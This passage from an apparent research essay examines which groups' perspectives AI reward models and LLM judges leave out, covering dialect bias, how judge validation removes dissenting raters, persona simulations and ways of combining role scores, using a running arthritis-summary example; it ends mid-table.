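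They also checked whether reward models that score higher on RewardBench are better at avoiding stereotypes. RewardBench is a standard benchmark that measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. Among the 24 models with published scores, higher scores correlated with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) and religious ones (0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37. With only 24 models, this is weak evidence that higher-scoring models stereotype more, and no evidence that they stereotype less. A developer who picks the top model on the benchmark therefore can't assume that it treats every group well.

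Christian and colleagues found a skew that recruiting different annotators may not remove. Apart from the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom", their Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher as answers to "the greatest thing ever", while the Gemma-based ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. In the underlying language models, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" mostly widened as the models got bigger. Shrinking such a gap took so much preference data that a few hundred ratings from arthritis patients probably wouldn't be enough.

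Neither study compares reward models with groups' survey answers, so it remains unclear whether newer models would rank the groups as Elle's seven did.

### Language and dialect

Perspectives are most obviously lost when a developer accepts ratings in only one language. OpenAI's collective alignment study, for instance, required participants to read English. But some speakers of the accepted language can lose out too. Many Black people in the United States and Canada speak African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Mire and colleagues tested how 17 reward models handle it.

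Researchers took 1,843 items from RewardBench, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and used a set of rules to rewrite all three parts in African American Language. The rewriting should not change which answer is better, but all 17 reward models picked the better answer less often on the rewritten items. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt, which was the same in both versions, was a request for help interpreting blood test results. When the answers were in mainstream English, one model gave a higher score to the cautious answer, which recommended seeing a professional. When they were in African American Language, it gave a higher score to the other answer, which cheerfully offered to read the results.

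The models also tended to score the mainstream version of an answer above the rewritten one, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Training a chatbot on such scores would teach it to reply in mainstream English to people who write to it in something else.

Some of this may come from the rewriting. Speakers who checked one of the two sets of rules said that it preserved meaning well, but rated its output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, mostly tweets. On these, six models significantly favoured mainstream English and nine favoured African American Language. Reward models normally score responses to prompts, and the tweets had none, so this result doesn't cancel the main finding, but it does make a general bias against the dialect less plausible.

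A later experiment is consistent with this. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave ten reward models from three developers the same reasoning problems in mainstream English and the African American dialect, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight models scored the two dialects significantly differently on average, but which dialect scored higher depended on the subject. Problems about algorithms scored higher in mainstream English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in the African American dialect. All the effects were small. When Elle scored single words and word fragments out of context, those found only in the dialects scored higher than those found only in mainstream English.

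Elle changed only the question, while Mire and colleagues changed the answers too, so Elle's results leave open whether reward models score an answer lower because of its dialect. Together, the two experiments suggest that no fixed correction, such as adding half a point to everything in the dialect, would work. Language models do seem to have trouble with the dialect, however. When Elle tested models on answering the problems themselves, accuracy fell by about 3 points if the question was in the dialect, a larger drop than when Elle translated the question into another language or corrupted some of its letters.

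What speakers want is also unclear. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English. An arthritis patient might want the app to understand her dialect but write its summary in mainstream English. The developer can't settle this from reward scores and would need to ask many speakers, who may well disagree.

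### Whom the literature describes

Developers and language models often get their idea of who matters from published research. One result is that MAJ-Eval's role lists never explicitly mention patients. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on whether language models represent demographic groups, either by imitating their members or by serving them. Because these papers are about representation, readers might expect them to say which people they cover.

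Of the papers, 36% did not specify a target population, 26% explicitly studied only the United States, and 16% did so implicitly, for example by using the category "Republican". Just 4% tried to cover the whole world. On average across demographic traits, 38% of the papers that used a trait did not list all its subgroups, so a reader might learn that a paper studied "gender" but not which genders. Only 22% of all the papers included any gender besides male and female.

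Papers that were vague about whom they studied were more likely to reach positive conclusions. Of those that stated no population, 45% concluded that language models are representative, compared with 22% of those that explicitly studied the United States and 11% of those that studied the world. Among papers that reached a positive conclusion about race, 47% did not report which racial groups they had studied, compared with 9% of those that reached a negative one.

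Sen and colleagues conclude that the field overestimates how representative these models are. That seems right, but part of the pattern comes from how they sorted the papers. They counted a paper that proposed a way to reduce bias as positive if the method worked, though such a result is not quite a claim that the model now represents everybody. Many papers with no stated population proposed such methods.

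The research also concentrates on a few traits. Gender and race were the most studied traits in the 211 papers, and Ghosh and Wilson's *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem* found a narrow focus on gender in ten years of work on AI bias. A developer who relies on this literature might check whether the arthritis evaluator treats men and women alike, but not think to check whether it serves people who are too tired to read a page.

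### Payment and expertise

The argument that payment shapes an evaluator's perspective is based more on incentives than on measurements. A hospital group that pays for summaries to save doctors' time will ask for criteria on length and accuracy, and the developer will add them because the contract depends on it. A criterion on fatigue can be missing even if nobody opposed it. A useful check is to ask who would complain if each criterion in the rubric were removed. If the answer is always the customer, the rubric probably leaves out people who can't pay.

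The choice of experts works in a similar way, except that the developer may not notice making it. When a judge that gives weight to fatigue looks inaccurate against rheumatologists' ratings, the developer will correct the judge, and the records will show the missing perspective as a corrected error.

### How validation removes dissent

Even if a panel includes the right people, some of their views can be lost when the developer picks an AI judge to stand in for it. Developers usually choose the judge that best matches the panel's average, so they are less likely to choose one that reflects a minority view.

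In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three certified examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. They all had the same question, model answer and official grading rules.

The examiners disagreed mostly about three answers to one question. Each answer reached the right conclusion without citing a section of the law that was decisive in the model answer. Under the official rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 points with "unusable" reasoning and 7 to 8 points with "good" reasoning. The rules don't specify which label fits a missing citation, so they allow both a strict and a lenient reading. Examiner A read them strictly and gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while Examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8.

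The LLM judges did not divide in the same way. On these three answers, 22 of the 26 gave an average score of at least 5, three averaged between 4.5 and 5, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came near examiner A, with an average of 2.3. Even its scores were inconsistent, at 1, 0.5 and 5.5. The lenient majority included large and small models from many companies.

We can work out from the published scores how examiner A's view would fare in validation. The three examiners' marks for the disputed answers average 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8, a middling verdict that none of them gave. The table shows how far each grader's marks are from the examiners' average.

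| Grader | Average error on the 3 disputed answers | Average error on all 15 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of examiner A | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Perfect copy of examiner B | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A developer who used this measure would choose Claude 4.6 Opus over a flawless imitation of certified examiner A, even though A's marks are part of the average. A judge that imitates a lone dissenter does even worse when the panel is larger. If nine clinicians give a summary 8 out of 10 and one patient gives it 2 because it leaves out fatigue, the average is 7.4. A judge that scores like the clinicians is off by 0.6, and one that scores like the patient is off by 5.4.

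The usual statistics can make this loss look like an improvement. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.36 for the three examiners and 0.77 for the three LLM judges that the researchers studied most closely. Without the disputed answers, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the LLM judges. The LLM judges' higher agreement therefore came mostly from not sharing examiner A's view.

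Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that choosing judges by agreement filters out the minority reading, but they did not run such a selection. Their pool had almost nothing to filter out, since no judge consistently read the rules as examiner A did. The evidence also comes from only one dissenter and three answers to a single question. Examiner A may simply have been too harsh. If so, the bar council should say so in its rules, where candidates can see it, rather than leave the matter to an average.

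A developer can avoid some of the damage by reporting a judge's agreement with each rater or role separately. Merging written criteria can do similar damage, as it did to minority criteria in OpenAI's CoVal.

### People whom user feedback cannot reveal

Feedback after release, which many developers hope will expose whatever they missed, does help with users who are willing to complain. It leaves out people who are affected by the product but don't use it, such as a patient whose doctor reads the AI's summary for her, because they never see a feedback button.

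Having more doctors rate the summaries would still only show what doctors notice. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that a doctor could easily miss, those in details about age. Three language models summarised the research behind 44 published medical reviews, each about children, adults or older adults. All three models dropped some details about age and invented others. Summaries about adults were the worst on both counts, perhaps because writers treat adults as the default and say less about their age.

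The models were small or old, and current ones probably do better. Still, a summary can be fluent, short and otherwise accurate but omit the trial participants' ages. A doctor might rate it highly and prescribe the drug to a 78-year-old patient, although the trial enrolled nobody over 60. If the drug makes the patient ill, she will blame the drug or her age, because she never saw the summary.

Feedback also misses people who tried the product and left. Suppose 200 patients try a public app. 60 of them quit because the first summary is too hard to read, and the other 140 rate the app 4.5 out of 5 on average. The developer sees only the ratings from those who stayed. If the developer trains the next version on those ratings, that version may suit the 140 even better and drive away more people like the 60.

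The developer has to look outside the product to learn about these groups, for instance through pharmacists, patient organisations or clinics that treat people who don't read English.

### Errors and defensible exclusions

Some exclusions are reasonable. A seller of fake cures should have no say in the score, and an evaluator for summaries of adult drug trials doesn't need a role for children. An exclusion is defensible if the reason for it bears on the person's claim to be represented and the developer could state it openly to that person. For example, the developer could say that the person's interests aren't at stake, if that is true, or that another role on the list already represents those interests, if somebody has checked.

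A developer may leave out patients who need an interpreter because it couldn't find any or couldn't afford to ask them. These reasons explain the omission but don't weaken the patients' claim to be represented, so the developer should treat their absence as a known fault.

The same view can be left out deliberately or without anyone deciding to exclude it. If the Thai bar council considered both readings of its rules and adopted the lenient one, it would be excluding examiner A's view for a reason that people could dispute. If a developer picked the judge closest to an average, that view could disappear without anyone having decided against it. The scores might be identical, but only in the first case could a candidate or an examiner find out what happened and object.

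A defensible exclusion can also stop being defensible when the summaries are put to a new use. Leaving children off the list is fine until the hospital group starts using the summaries on its paediatric ward.

### Whether demographic categories are the right ones

Much of the evidence on who is left out is broken down by age, race, gender or income. One objection is that these categories are poor predictors of what a person thinks. Two women of 60 with the same income may want different things from a summary, and a developer who recruits one person from each demographic group could end up with a panel that looks varied but whose members share the same views.

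Sen and colleagues cite earlier findings that demographic traits are of limited use in explaining how people label subjective material, and say the same seems to hold when language models do the labelling. Elle's attempts to steer reward models with demographic descriptions mostly failed, though the fault may lie in the reward models rather than the descriptions. Mire and colleagues warn against treating all speakers of a dialect as alike. The Anthropic project on public principles avoided the problem by grouping participants by how they voted.

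Some demographic patterns, however, are hard to dismiss. In Elle's study of seven reward models, the correlation between the models' rankings was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for US citizenship. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because income has only a few brackets to rank. They also describe how reward models treat the groups, not how much the groups' members agree.

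That distinction largely answers the objection. A category can be a good guide to who gets worse treatment even if it is a poor guide to what people think. A reward model can make more mistakes when speakers of African American Language write to it, even if those speakers disagree with each other about medical summaries. Sen and colleagues give another example, in which a failure became visible only when researchers added a category. Two studies that divided people only into men and women found that language models could simulate the US population, while two that also included nonbinary people found that they could not.

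Experience of the illness is probably a better basis for the arthritis evaluator's roles than demographic traits. What patients need from the summary depends directly on how long they have had arthritis, whether they read the summary themselves and how much the drug tires them. The developer should still record raters' age, language and ethnicity, with their consent, and compare the evaluator's mistakes across those groups. If the evaluator is less accurate for older patients, the developer should fix that even if older patients have no distinctive view of what makes a good summary.

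## Filling each role with people, proxies or simulations

Suppose the arthritis developer has put "patient whose doctor reads the summary" on its role list and now needs judgements from that position. It could recruit such patients or use a *proxy*, meaning a person, organisation or simulation that provides judgements in place of the role's members. The proxy could be a carer, a specialist nurse, a patient organisation or a language model with a persona.

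The options differ in cost, fidelity (how closely the judgements match those members would make) and authority (whether members have given anyone the right to speak for them).

| Who fills the role | Cost | Fidelity | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | Recruitment, pay and time | Best source on their own experience, though a handful may be unlike the rest | Can agree, object or walk out |
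| Carers, professionals, advocates | Often lower, because they are easier to find | Know many cases, but pass on only what they notice | Depends on whether the members chose them |
| Language model with a persona | Cents per judgement | Fair for the average of a large group, poor for individuals and small groups | None |

### Carers, clinicians and advocates

A specialist nurse who has met hundreds of arthritis patients can represent a wider range of experiences than a newly diagnosed patient, who knows only her own case. But human proxies have their own concerns, which may differ from those of the people they represent. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives the example of autism, where carers and relatives may press for medical treatment while autistic people want accommodations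 and less stigma. It also mentions research in which sighted people wore blindfolds to stand in for blind people, although blind people move through the world quite differently.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people guess what a group thinks. Its main dataset has 120 online comments. For each comment, at least 50 American crowdworkers from a given group said whether they personally found it toxic, and other people then estimated what share of the group had said yes. Outsiders made larger errors than members did, especially when women estimated men's judgements. A nurse who predicts patients' ratings is doing the same kind of task, though drug trials are very different from toxic comments.

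Members weren't especially good at it either, and a single language model made smaller errors than a single member. So a developer with one patient on a panel should ask for her own opinion rather than "what patients think", and should recruit more patients.

The proxy who best predicts people's judgments may not be the one with the most authority to speak for them. The nurse may predict patients' ratings better than the chair of a patient organisation, but if the organisation holds elections, its members can replace the chair.

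### What participatory design adds to consultation

In the Scandinavian projects that began participatory design, workers could do more than comment. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, for example, studied employers' plans for new computer systems so that its members could form their own demands. Agreements between unions and employers then gave workers a right to information about new systems and some influence over them.

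In later projects, workers and researchers also designed the technology together. In the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, Nordic graphic workers and researchers built mock-ups of page-layout equipment from cheap materials, including cardboard. A typographer could act out a day's work at the mock-up and find its faults before anyone built the real machine. People often can't describe this kind of knowledge in an interview because they notice it only while working.

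Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, use a scale of participation with four levels: consult, include, collaborate and own. For the arthritis evaluator, the levels might look like this:

- **Consult:** patients choose between pairs of summaries that the developer picked.
- **Include:** patients discuss particular choices, such as whether fatigue should be a criterion.
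- **Collaborate:** patients and developers draft the rubric together and try it on real summaries.
- **Own:** patients decide what the evaluator is for, and whether there should be one.

Reward models usually get their data through the narrowest form of consultation, in which people choose between outputs they are given. If a patient has to choose between two summaries that both leave out fatigue, her choice can't show that she wanted it included, and neither can more choices between summaries like these. Patients who help write the criteria can say that summaries should cover fatigue.

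### A study of participants testing a definition

Asking people for input on the criteria is less common than asking them for ratings, but Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*. They separate the definition of what an evaluation measures from the instrument that measures it, such as a rubric or classifier. People with no technical training can argue about the definition, and a machine can then apply the instrument to any number of outputs.

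Their test case was *erasure*, roughly speech that disempowers social groups by treating people as more alike than they are. An earlier team had defined it and listed twelve patterns, such as denying that a group exists, playing down its suffering, or confusing it with another group. Nguyen and colleagues held six two-hour workshops in New York with 23 adults. Participants described their own experiences before hearing the word "erasure". They then proposed definitions, wrote examples, and sorted prepared statements into erasure, harmful but not erasure, and not harmful. They saw the existing definition only after these exercises, and then criticised it.

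Participants mostly agreed with the definition but disagreed about which cases it covered. They thought that limiting an event to women excludes people without erasing anyone. They considered it erasure if the event notice also said that trans women should make their own spaces, because that implies trans women aren't women.

They also found gaps in the definition. It didn't cover failure to credit a group's cultural contributions, as when a company sells a repackaged version of mahjong as an original creation. It also applied to one statement at a time, while several participants cared about patterns. One said it would be erasure if a model made the same assumption about couples in love stories even after 100 prompts.

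An evaluator that scores answers one by one also misses faults that only appear across many answers. For example, one summary might reasonably leave out fatigue because the trial barely measured it, but a summariser that leaves it out every time has a fault.

Workshop participants came up with examples for only some of the twelve patterns, though they recognised the others when they saw them, so a complete list still needs specialists. When they read the finished definition, they tended to say it looked reasonable, so Nguyen and colleagues advise facilitators to hold it back at first and later ask directly what is missing. The arthritis developer could start by asking patients about a time when drug information let them down, and show them its draft rubric afterwards.

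Each participant received $75, for a total of $1,725. By Chen and colleagues' cost estimate for MAJ-Eval, simulating one extra group for 100,000 summaries would cost about three times that total. The $1,725 excludes recruitment, rooms and weeks of analysis, but it suggests that participants' pay is not what makes this kind of work expensive.

The study has limits as evidence. Nguyen and colleagues invited all 57 people who completed the screening survey, and 23 came. Most were aged 25 to 34, 14 used AI every day, and the group leaned liberal, which matters because erasure is a political topic. The researchers kept control of the definition and describe their use of participatory design as instrumental, meaning that they wanted to improve measurement rather than hand over authority. They haven't yet built an instrument from the revised definition, so nobody knows whether the workshops would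 make scores more accurate.

### Unpaid work and universal models

Critics of participation in AI worry that it can benefit the company more than the participants. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, point out that millions of people already take part without knowing it. These people label images when they prove to a website that they are human, and they correct a system's mistakes as they use it, usually for no pay. Calling this "participation" makes them sound like the company's partners, when the company is extracting work from them.

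Open consultation can also be just for show. Where cities require a workshop before they grant a building permit, experts may hold one and ignore the results. International development agencies have used participation to overcome local resistance to their projects. Sloane and colleagues call such practices "participation-washing". They want companies to ask for consent, offer a way to opt out, and pay people for work that improves a product. They also doubt that a profit-seeking company can build the long-term, equal relationships they consider just.

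In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues share the worry about co-optation and recommend asking who the main beneficiaries should be. The arthritis developer might pay a patient $75 for an idea that improves a product it sells to hospitals for years. That could still be fair if the patient knew the terms and the summaries got better for people like her.

Suresh and colleagues raise a different objection that applies even to a company with good intentions. A general-purpose model may serve almost any use, so it has no definite community that could shape it. They call this limit the *participatory ceiling*. In their view, participants had little at stake even in Anthropic's project on public principles, because nobody could guarantee or easily trace how a vote would change the model.

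One proposal is to move participation closer to where AI is used. An intermediate "subfloor" would hold shared data, norms and rules for one field, such as clinical care, and communities would shape specific applications built on it. This suits evaluators well because no single organisation would have to start from nothing. For example, patient organisations for many diseases could agree that every trial summary must report effects on daily life, and arthritis patients could add that fatigue is one of them.

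Nguyen and colleagues' approach partly addresses the problem of scale, since people argue over a definition once and a machine applies it many times. It doesn't resolve the complaint about power. Partnership on AI's *What This Resource is For*, a draft guide for companies that work with marginalised communities, warns that engagement doesn't fix wider social and economic problems. The critics' objections seem strongest against companies that present consultation as shared control. A developer can easily avoid doing so by telling participants, before they start, which decisions are open and who will make them.

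### How models misrepresent groups

Simulations avoid unpaid labour by replacing people with models. To test what is lost, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 participants covering 16 American identities and compared their answers with those of four language models from 2023, including GPT-4, told to speak as members of those groups. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to.

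When asked what life is like for a group, the models often answered more like the outsiders than like its members. Wang and colleagues compared the answers on six measures for each of four models, giving 24 comparisons per group. The model was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

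This is probably because text that names a group is often written about its members, not by them. A blind person who writes about immigration online seldom mentions being blind. Using identity-coded names instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman" brought the models' answers closer to Black participants' own, but a gap remained.

On nearly every measure, a hundred answers from a model also varied less than a hundred answers from people in the same group. Raising the randomness setting didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. Wang and colleagues' third concern is that a prompt such as "answer as a woman" treats gender as the explanation for the answer. If the aim was only to get varied answers, random personas with hobbies and pets worked at least as well as identity prompts on most of the models.

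For evaluators, the study's most relevant finding is that the models no longer sounded more like outsiders when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to reword something positively. This was because the identity in the prompt hardly changed their answers. The finding is only mildly reassuring, since a patient persona that scores summaries much as the model would without it does little harm but doesn't represent patients either.

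Some newer models do better. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compares how people and models rate the credibility of political headlines. People found headlines that favoured their own side more credible than those that favoured the other. GPT 5.2 reproduced 86% of that gap, a Gemma model showed a much smaller one, and a Llama model showed none.

*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared the impressions that 193 human annotators and five open models gave of 50 groups defined by combinations of identities. The models rated marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than the people did, and privileged groups more positively. Model answers differed from human answers by 1.5 to 2 times a baseline for variation within the human answers. The models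 also matched human answers more closely for some groups than for others. For disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status, every model fell below the four-fifths threshold that the researchers had set for treating groups comparably.

This experiment tests models as stand-ins for people who judge a group, rather than for its members. It still matters for an evaluator, because a model that judges a group unfavorably seems a poor choice to represent it.

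### Predicting individuals and predicting averages

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) gives strong reasons to doubt that a fuller persona, like the detailed ones in MAJ-Eval, would fix these problems. The paper splits each person's answer to a question into the average human answer and that person's deviation from it. A simulation can look accurate just by predicting the average.

That mostly happened in the four datasets they examined. The models' predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variance in people's deviations. Predicting that each person would give the other participants' average answer, with no persona, was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets.

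People's answers change from day to day in ways no model could predict. But in one dataset, where the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of the variance in deviations was stable. The model captured about a twelfth to a ninth of this stable part, depending on the measure. Most of the rest was specific to particular questions, on which people differ in ways that a general description doesn't reveal.

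Longer personas helped only a little. In another dataset, the explained share rose from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning one model on people's earlier answers made its predictions almost as varied as real answers, but the predictions matched individual people less well than before. A model given the persona of Margaret, a 68-year-old retired teacher with stiff hands, will probably score a summary much as the average person would, even if the real Margaret would score it differently.

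However, an evaluator often needs the group's average opinion rather than Margaret's. Amin and colleagues have the best evidence for using simulation to estimate that average. In one of their tests, a single model estimate of the share of women who would find a comment toxic was about as accurate as averaging the direct answers of three to five women.

This is less surprising than it sounds. If a share p of a group would say yes, the average of k members' yes-or-no answers has an expected squared error of

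p(1 − p) / k

If 70% of patients would call a summary unclear, one patient's answer has an expected squared error of 0.21 as an estimate of that share, and the average of four patients' answers has 0.053. A model whose estimate is typically off by 23 percentage points is about as accurate as those four patients. Averaging twenty patients' answers would reduce the squared error to about 0.011, or a typical miss of 10 points. Asking the model twenty times wouldn't help much, because it tends to repeat the same mistake.

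The advantage shrinks for some of the people an evaluator is most likely to miss. Amin and colleagues found that a model's errors grew as groups became more specific and, generally, as they became less common. Human estimators outperformed most models at estimating the differences between men's and non-binary people's judgements. Letting a model reason at length sometimes made its estimates worse, because it began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people would say. An arthritis patient who needs an interpreter belongs to a specific and fairly rare group, so she is a bad candidate for simulation.

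Even an accurate average covers only ratings. A current model can mention fatigue when it plays an arthritis patient, because patients and researchers have written about it for decades. A simulation trained on the medical literature from before patients drew attention to fatigue would probably have overlooked it, as clinicians did. A current model would probably also miss anything that patients have noticed about a new drug but nobody has written down.

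In *Persona Alchemy*, Kim, Chang and Wang built five stakeholder agents for the debate over renewable energy and showed that they responded in consistent patterns to contradictory information. This consistency isn't evidence of accuracy, because an agent could respond consistently but quite differently from the people it represents.

### Simulated absentees in a student assembly

Personas may be more useful for starting a discussion than for settling it. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) reports using them this way at a three-day student assembly on how a university should cut its emissions. The 19 delegates were student volunteers who already cared about the subject, so the assembly lacked staff, local residents and people with little interest in the environment.

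In a one-hour session, a tool built on GPT-4o transcribed each small group's discussion and proposed three absent stakeholders, often a local business owner or a member of the facilities staff. Delegates chose one and read what that person might dispute or find missing. They could also have the tool write a question for a panel of experts.

Delegates most liked how the tool prompted discussion of missing perspectives, and least liked the questions, which some found general or redundant. Most of the questions never reached the panel, but a few did in altered form, including one about how small businesses could afford greener practices. One delegate said a simulated shopkeeper cared about the climate but couldn't afford to act on it. Another warned that the tool could become a poor substitute for bringing in different people.

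After the assembly, delegates also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them. But they had spent the day in other discussions too, there was no control group, and Fulay and Roy didn't ask any business owners or facilities staff whether the personas were right. The session is decent evidence that a simulation can help a group notice whom it has forgotten. The arthritis developer could likewise use personas to collect questions to put to patients.

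### Correcting personas with a small human sample

Even if a persona is a poor stand-in on its own, it might still add something to a limited set of human ratings. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a way to combine the two when the people who gave ratings differ from the people the developer cares about. Their estimate of the average rating in the target group is

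estimate = (average of m over the target group) + (1/N) × Σ a × (Y − m)

Here m is a predicted rating. It comes from a statistical model that learns from the available human ratings and uses the rater's characteristics, the content and the persona's rating as clues. Y is a rating that a real person gave, so Y − m is the prediction's error. N is the size of the human sample, including people who dropped out, and the sum runs over that sample. The weight a is zero for anyone who dropped out. For everyone else, it is

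a = (how common such cases are in the target group ÷ how common they are in the sample) ÷ (chance that such a person finishes)

Imagine that the developer wants the average rating that arthritis patients would give one summary. It invites 100 patients, but too few of them have had the disease for long, and those are also more likely to be too tired to finish. (The figures are invented.)

| | Newly diagnosed | Long-term |
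|---|---|---|
| Share of the target group | 40% | 60% |
| Invited | 80 | 20 |
| Gave a rating | 60 | 10 |
| Average rating | 7 | 4 |
| Predicted rating (m) | 7 | 6 |
| Weight (a) | 0.67 | 6 |

The right answer is 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.2. A plain average of the 70 ratings gives 6.6, because most of them come from newly diagnosed patients. The predictions alone give 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.4, because they are too high for long-term patients. The correction is 10 × 6 × (4 − 6) ÷ 100 = −1.2, which brings the estimate to 5.2.

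The method is called doubly robust because it still works if either the predictions or the weights are wrong, but not both. If the predictions had been right, their errors would average zero and the weights wouldn't matter. Here the predictions are wrong, but the weights are right and correct for the errors. A developer who forgot about dropout would get the weights wrong too, giving long-term patients a weight of 3 and arriving at a wrong estimate of 5.8.

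In practice both parts are always somewhat wrong. The mathematical guarantee requires the product of their errors to shrink faster than 1/√N as the samples grow, so one part can be fairly rough if the other is good. The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- People with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, rate the same content alike in the sample and in the target group.
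- Every kind of person in the sample has some chance of finishing.
- Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who finish would give the same ratings as those who drop out.
- Every kind of person and content in the target group also occurs in the sample.
- The persona's rating depends only on the recorded characteristics, the content and chance.

The arthritis developer could easily break some of these. If exhausted patients drop out and nobody recorded how tired they were, the weights can't make up for their absence. If the sample has no patients who need an interpreter, there is nobody to weight up. The ten long-term patients who responded also have a lot of influence, because each counts nine times as much as a newly diagnosed patient.

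Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew the true average. One test used conversations from PRISM, with GPT-5's ratings in place of human ones, and the other used real people's safety ratings from the DICES dataset. They varied how unrepresentative the sample was, how many raters dropped out and how good the personas were. *Coverage* in the table is how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average, so it should be about 95%.

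| Method | Error, PRISM (scale 1–100) | Coverage, PRISM | Error, DICES (scale 1–4) | Coverage, DICES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Human sample alone | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| RePPI, an earlier way to combine them | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The doubly robust method did best on every measure shown, and persona ratings alone did worst. The doubly robust method's coverage on real human ratings was 86%, short of 95%, so a developer would treat its intervals as somewhat too narrow. For most of these tests, the researchers made the personas by adding controlled errors to the ratings. When they used real models on DICES, the personas' ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with people's, from 0.23 for GPT-4o Mini to 0.43 for GPT-5. The doubly robust method still had much better coverage than RePPI.

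### When a role needs real members

A simulation seems acceptable when the developer wants the average rating of a large, well-documented group and has a sample of real ratings to check it against. Prescribing doctors are a good example because they write a great deal about what they want from evidence, and a few dozen could rate enough summaries to show whether the simulated persona is inaccurate. The model could then score the remaining summaries, with new human ratings collected from time to time, as Amin and colleagues recommend.

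Simulation is also reasonable for early exploration. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes proposals to "simulate then validate", where researchers use simulated people to decide which studies are worth running with real ones. Wang and colleagues also accept that simulation may be justified if it supplements human participants, or if taking part would expose people to distressing material.

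Real members are necessary when the developer is deciding what to measure, because simulations are weak at this. A persona can apply a criterion on fatigue to 100,000 summaries, but patients should decide whether "mentions fatigue" is enough or whether the summary has to tell them if they could still work a full day. Simulations are also weak, and real members necessary, when the group is small or little studied, or when its members disagree in ways that would change the score.

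The same holds whenever the developer wants to claim that patients agreed to something, even if a model could predict every patient's rating perfectly. A persona can't refuse to take part, complain that the developer ignored it, or tell other patients what happened.

Young children need a guardian to speak for them, and people who are very ill may need one too. Patients who need an interpreter can answer for themselves if the developer pays for one. If the developer can't find any such patients, it should leave the role visibly empty, because a simulated persona would make the list look complete and remove the main reason to keep looking.

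## Combining the roles into one score

Once each role has judged a summary, the developer needs an *aggregation rule*, which turns the roles' judgements into one score or ranking. Some rules give a role on the list no influence.

Take again the two summaries of an arthritis drug trial. The clinician, researcher and patient give summary A scores of 9, 8 and 2, and summary B scores of 7, 7 and 8. With equal weights, B wins by 7.33 to 6.33. Now let the patient's weight be p, and split the rest equally between the clinician and the researcher:

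A's score = 8.5 × (1 − p) + 2p = 8.5 − 6.5p

B's score = 7 × (1 − p) + 8p = 7 + p

B wins only if p is greater than 0.2. With a weight of 0.1, the patient can't change the result. Even if she gave A 0 and B 10, A would still win 7.65 to 7.30.

Equal weights don't rule this out if the list contains many similar roles. Suppose the developer adds more professional roles that, on average, score the summaries as the clinician and researcher do. A and B tie when there are four professionals and one patient, but A wins once there are five professionals, although nobody decided to make the patient matter less. This is another reason to merge the trial researcher with the systematic reviewer if they want the same things.

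A role's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. If a simulated patient scores every summary between 7 and 7.5, it can move an equally weighted mean of three roles by at most 0.17 points. The developer should therefore check whether the roles' judgements differ at all.

A role can lose its influence before anyone scores a summary. In *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had worked on teams that evaluate language models. In most teams, one party had the final say over which criteria to include. One interviewee described colleagues who picked only the requirements they thought the model could judge correctly, which left out much of what the experts had told them. If fatigue is hard for a model to judge, a team could leave it out, and the patient role would then have no criterion on fatigue, however large its weight.

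### Minimums, vetoes and votes

A weighted mean is only one possible rule. The table applies several rules to the same scores. The last column shows how highly the patient would have to rate A for A to win, if every other score stayed the same.

| Rule | Summary A | Summary B | Winner | Patient's rating of A needed for A to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
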